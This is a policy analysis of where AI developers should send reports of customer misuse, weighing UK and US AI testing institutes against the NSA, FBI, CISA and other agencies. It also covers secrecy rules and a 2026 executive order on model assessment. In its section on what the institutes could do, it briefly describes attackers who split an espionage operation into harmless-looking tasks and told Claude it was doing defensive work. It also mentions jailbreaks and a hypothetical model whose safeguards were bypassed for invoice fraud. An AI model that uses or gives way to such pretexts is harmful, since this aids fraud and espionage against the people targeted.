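The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has accepted refusals on several of these grounds, though none of the following cases was about AISI. ICO's *Department for Business & Trade (DBT)* (2025) allowed the department to withhold details of a minister's dealings with the defence company Anduril, on grounds of confidence and commercial interests. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) allowed AISI's former parent department to withhold information about meetings with Amazon,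 on grounds of commercial interests. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) accepted the same department's use of the national security exemption for information about the 2024 general election, after the department had released part of what the requester wanted.

A misuse report from a company would fit the confidence exemption easily, because the government would have received it from someone else. AISI's own test results fit less well, since its staff produced them. To withhold them, the government would probably have to argue that releasing them would reveal something the company had shared in confidence, damage the company's business or endanger security.

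The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main American law behind exchanges of threat intelligence, was still in force on 5 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that Congress had extended it to the end of September, and that a stopgap then extended it to 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035.

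Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the Act's main protections, which exempt shared information from freedom-of-information requests, limit the company's liability for sharing it and preserve legal privilege. The Act applies to "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that attackers use, and to defensive measures. The wording of a jailbreak might count as an indicator because it describes a way to defeat a security control, but an account of three customers who wrote fake invoices mostly would not.

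The Act lets companies share indicators with any federal agency, but it generally limits their liability only if they use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. A company that sent indicators directly to CAISI would probably keep the exemption from disclosure but might lose the protection from lawsuits.

### The argument over secrecy

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies would otherwise disclose less. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a coalition of 35 industry groups made this argument to Congress about cyberattack data. The groups would benefit from the legal protection they are asking for, so their warning is not neutral evidence. It is still plausible, particularly for AISI and CAISI, which cannot compel companies to disclose information. But Anthropic and OpenAI already publish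 accounts of misuse voluntarily, which suggests that companies can tolerate some publicity when they control the details.

Secrecy also keeps flaws from attackers. When the UK government refused a request about its meetings with technology firms, it cited the "mosaic effect", in which hostile actors combine individually harmless facts into a picture of the firms' vulnerabilities. This is a strong reason to withhold the wording of a jailbreak that still works, but a much weaker reason to withhold a general result. In its public summary of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, NIST said that jailbreaks usually worked, without reproducing any of them.

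The Next Web reports another worry, from several federal officials, that government access to unreleased models could attract foreign spies. That risk is a reason to keep the material secret, but also to give it to fewer agencies, because each agency that holds a copy gives spies another place to steal it from.

Budd, one of the critics, argues that publishing test results helps other researchers and lets businesses avoid insecure models, citing CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Budd accepts that the NSA's expertise is needed and asks for publication only "to the extent possible".

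Five Democratic senators, including Warner, objected in August 2026 to the secrecy around the June order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it had to switch off both models worldwide. Outsiders could not judge whether the flaw justified the shutdown. The senators asked for public standards that distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They accepted that part of the answer might have to be classified, and asked the government to protect companies' confidential business information.

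Secrecy can also leave other companies exposed. The preamble that defeated the new Heron model might work on a rival's model too, and if the agreement stops CAISI from warning the rival, the rival's customers stay at risk. The long-standing compromise in software security is that whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first, allows time for a fix and then publishes. AISI and the NCSC have jointly examined how far that approach suits AI safeguards. The approach could work well for vulnerability reports, although some jailbreaks are hard to fix completely.

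A misuse report never becomes safe to publish in full. Even after the three Heron accounts were closed, naming the cardholder or the hospitals could still harm them. An institute could, however, publish the method without identifying the people involved, as Anthropic did in its 2025 reports.

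## Should misuse reports go to bodies that focus on national security?

A misuse report may name suspects and identify victims, so who receives it matters more than who receives a test result. Both institutes now concentrate on national security, and AISI also studies crime. They can use the method behind a sophisticated attack to build a test. But neither can freeze a payment or arrest anyone, so a company that discovers a crime in progress needs to tell someone else as well.

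### What changed in 2025

When the UK government launched its institute in 2023, it asked for research on a wide range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025, he narrowed its priorities to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team does research, and one of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

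Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but the new focus would protect people from those who want to use AI against Britain's institutions and "way of life". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, was "deeply concerned" that the new remit left out bias. He argued that the government risked neglecting harms that the old institute had publicly promised to tackle. AI can do serious damage without the involvement of criminals or spies, for example when a faulty system wrongly denies people welfare payments.

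This objection to the remit as a whole is a good one, but it is weaker when applied to misuse reports. The change gave AISI a clearer interest in fraud and child abuse, which made it a more natural recipient for reports about them. AISI also kept some of its broader research, such as its work with Google DeepMind on how AI affects users emotionally.

The American change went further. In 2024 the US institute's strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security". NIST now tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also examines foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and represents the US against "burdensome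 and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

Some AI safety advocates were pleased with the result. MacKenzie reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. He approved of the focus on security flaws and on both American and foreign models, and asked Congress to give the centre enough resources and authority. But CAISI's published list of tasks includes nothing like the work of AISI's criminal misuse team.

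### How authority moved towards the NSA

In June 2026 President Trump gave the leading role in assessing models' hacking abilities to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of the decision, Executive Order 14409. It sets up a process with four steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
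2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a licensing scheme. If the company behind the hypothetical Heron submitted a successor, the NSA could tell the company that the model is covered without revealing the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that developers may therefore be unable to predict whether a model will be covered, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria.

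The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and they consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order also lists several officials for the NSA's director to consult when judging an individual model, but none are from Commerce or NIST.

The order does not give any agency the job of receiving misuse reports either. It creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a place to centralise information on "vulnerabilities and threats", which could include reports about attackers. But the order itself mentions only vulnerabilities and patches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compares the clearinghouse to the planned AI-ISAC, which CAISI would help to lead.

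The White House completed the voluntary framework in August 2026. An official gave no details of what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, Axios reported that only participating companies would see the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order did not require publication, and the White House declined to comment. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with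 foreign governments, which would directly affect AISI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. With no outside check, an error in the benchmark could go unnoticed. The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, with government agencies still making the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

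The government does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. The order partly addresses it by requiring the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, among others. But these officials all work for the same administration, and the director does not need their agreement. When the White House faced a related complaint in June that the order duplicated CAISI's work, spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

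CAISI no longer has the main say in the government's assessment of hacking abilities, but it still has its testing agreements and leads unclassified evaluations. It also covers biological and chemical risks, while the NSA's benchmark measures only cyber abilities. In late November CAISI asked for public comments on NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

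CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months.

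Earlier in October, Trump had put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that told companies to report incidents involving their models. A company that reports misuse to CAISI is therefore reporting to a government whose most senior AI official also heads the intelligence community.

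### What the institutes could do with a report

The institutes' technical skill is the main reason to tell them about misuse. In the Chinese espionage case that Anthropic published in November 2025, the attackers split their operation into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive work for a security firm. The police could record this method, but AISI or CAISI could try it on a dozen models to see which ones are still vulnerable. They could then add it to their standard tests, so that developers would learn of the weakness before releasing their next models.

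Access to classified knowledge would also help. An institute with contacts in the intelligence services might learn that a method in a company's report matches one that a foreign state has used elsewhere. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government is "very robust" and rests on Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five English-speaking countries. The partnership could let the two governments compare cases that no single company could connect.

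Reporting to these bodies would also be convenient, because the leading developers already have staff who deal with CAISI and AISI, secure ways to send them files, and confidentiality agreements. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that CAISI already tests models voluntarily before release, so the government could identify threats through existing channels without a new law. It also fears that a new regulatory choke point would become a political tool. Companies could send misuse reports through the same channels, although receiving them is not part of CAISI's official role.

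Most of these benefits depend on the method a report describes, which testers can use without knowing who the attacker was. Linking cases is the exception, because analysts may need account details or network addresses. A company could therefore send the institutes a version that doesn't identify the attacker by default and give the full report to investigators. This would also weaken several of the objections to the institutes.

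### Objections to the institutes as recipients

Much of the crime that AI companies detect is ordinary. The three Heron customers who sent fake invoices to hospitals were committing fraud, and no weapon or foreign government was involved. Nothing forbids CAISI from looking at such a case, and the words "such as" in its remit leave some room. But CAISI has a small budget and a list of national-security tasks, so it is unlikely to give the case priority. AISI is in a better position, because its criminal misuse team covers fraud and child abuse. But that team was set up for research, so it might analyse fraud reports for patterns without acting on any of them.

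A defender of the institutes can reply that CAISI does not have to handle these crimes because other bodies already do. For example, US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. Providers have no equivalent duty to report fraud, so a fraud report sent only to CAISI might lead to no action.

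The institutes are better suited to receiving a copy of an urgent report than to being its first recipient, because neither is a police force or an emergency service. Suppose Heron discovers on a Friday afternoon that a hospital plans to pay a fake invoice on Monday. AISI could work out how the customers got past Heron's safeguards, but someone needs to call the hospital and ask its bank to stop the payment. AISI could forward the report, but that would take time, and Heron may already know whom to contact.

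Privacy is a harder problem. Companies sometimes mistake honest work for an attack. A Danish hospital might use Heron to look for weaknesses in its own network, and the company might flag this as hacking. If the company sent the conversation to CAISI, a description of the hospital's weak points could reach the NSA, one of the agencies in the TRAINS taskforce that CAISI leads. The hospital would have little control over what happened next. Similarly, Ropes & Gray points out that under the June order, foreign developers would submit their models to an American signals intelligence agency.

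Choosing a different recipient might not solve this problem. The FBI belongs to the US intelligence community, and Britain's NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Leaving names and full conversations out of a report protects customers better than sending everything to a body with a less alarming name. Companies could also tell their customers in advance what they share, with whom and when.

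CAISI also has the job of promoting American industry, which creates a conflict of interest. It is supposed to help the US dominate international standards for AI, and a report that criminals prefer a particular American model could hurt that effort. ABC News describes critics who worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such decisions. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. CAISI's friendly relations with industry also help explain why companies talk to it. The conflict of interest would matter most if CAISI alone received a report and could decide whether to share it.

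Finally, both institutes depend on the goodwill of the companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the Commerce Department the results of certain safety tests, but not reports about customers, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force described incident reporting as an obligation, but its statement gave no penalties for refusing (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It is also unclear whether that obligation covers crimes by users. The legal publication Just Security argues that even compulsory review of models would need an existing legal power or a new law.

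Other critics think American companies have too little freedom to refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to the export controls that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The left-leaning think tank also fears political retaliation. It notes that the Pentagon has been fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk".

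This pressure could make companies less open about misuse. A narrow jailbreak reportedly led to the controls on Anthropic, so a company that tells the government how criminals got past its safeguards may be supplying evidence for an order against its own product. Fear might persuade a company to hand over a model that officials already know about, but officials cannot ask for a report they do not know exists. The government might receive more reports if it promised not to restrict a model solely because its developer reported misuse than if it made another demand.

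### What other agencies could do

Two American and two British agencies are realistic alternatives, and they have very different powers.

| Recipient | What it can do with a misuse report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Warn likely victims, publish alerts, help organisations recover, order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws | Cannot prosecute or arrest anyone |
| FBI (US) | Identify suspects, obtain warrants, ask banks to stop payments, work with foreign police | Has to choose among many cases, and may keep details secret to protect an investigation |
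| NCSC (UK) | Warn organisations, coordinate the response to major cyberattacks, compare a case with intelligence | Has no police powers, and focuses on cybersecurity |
| National Crime Agency (UK) | Investigate serious and organised crime, arrest suspects, work with foreign police | Leaves most smaller cases to other police forces |
| AISI and CAISI | Reproduce the method, test it on other models, advise developers | Cannot investigate suspects or manage an emergency |

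If the hospitals were American, the FBI would be the best first contact about the fake invoices. In Britain, a single case of this size would more likely go to the national fraud reporting service, which the City of London Police runs, than to the National Crime Agency. The agency might take an interest if the three accounts belonged to a larger gang. CISA or the NCSC could warn other hospitals if the customers had also tried to break into hospital networks.

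The June order makes the American division of labour clearer. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, and the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes during a break-in. The Heron customers didn't break into any computers, so their fraud would fall outside this priority, though it would still be a federal crime.

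Reports of a state-backed attack like the one Anthropic described would need to go to these bodies in a different order. CISA or the NCSC would need the technical indicators quickly, to warn organisations not yet attacked. The FBI would need the account records, and the NSA might recognise the group. CAISI and AISI could wait a few days for a description of how the attackers misled the model, because they would use it to improve tests, not to stop the attack.

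Sending different versions of a report to several agencies means more work for the company and more chances for a leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A single point of contact, with staff who decide which agency needs which part, would make reporting simpler. CISA and the NCSC seem better suited to run it than the testing institutes, because they already deal with victims and urgent warnings. They would still need an agreed way to pass fraud cases to the police and methods of misuse to the institutes.
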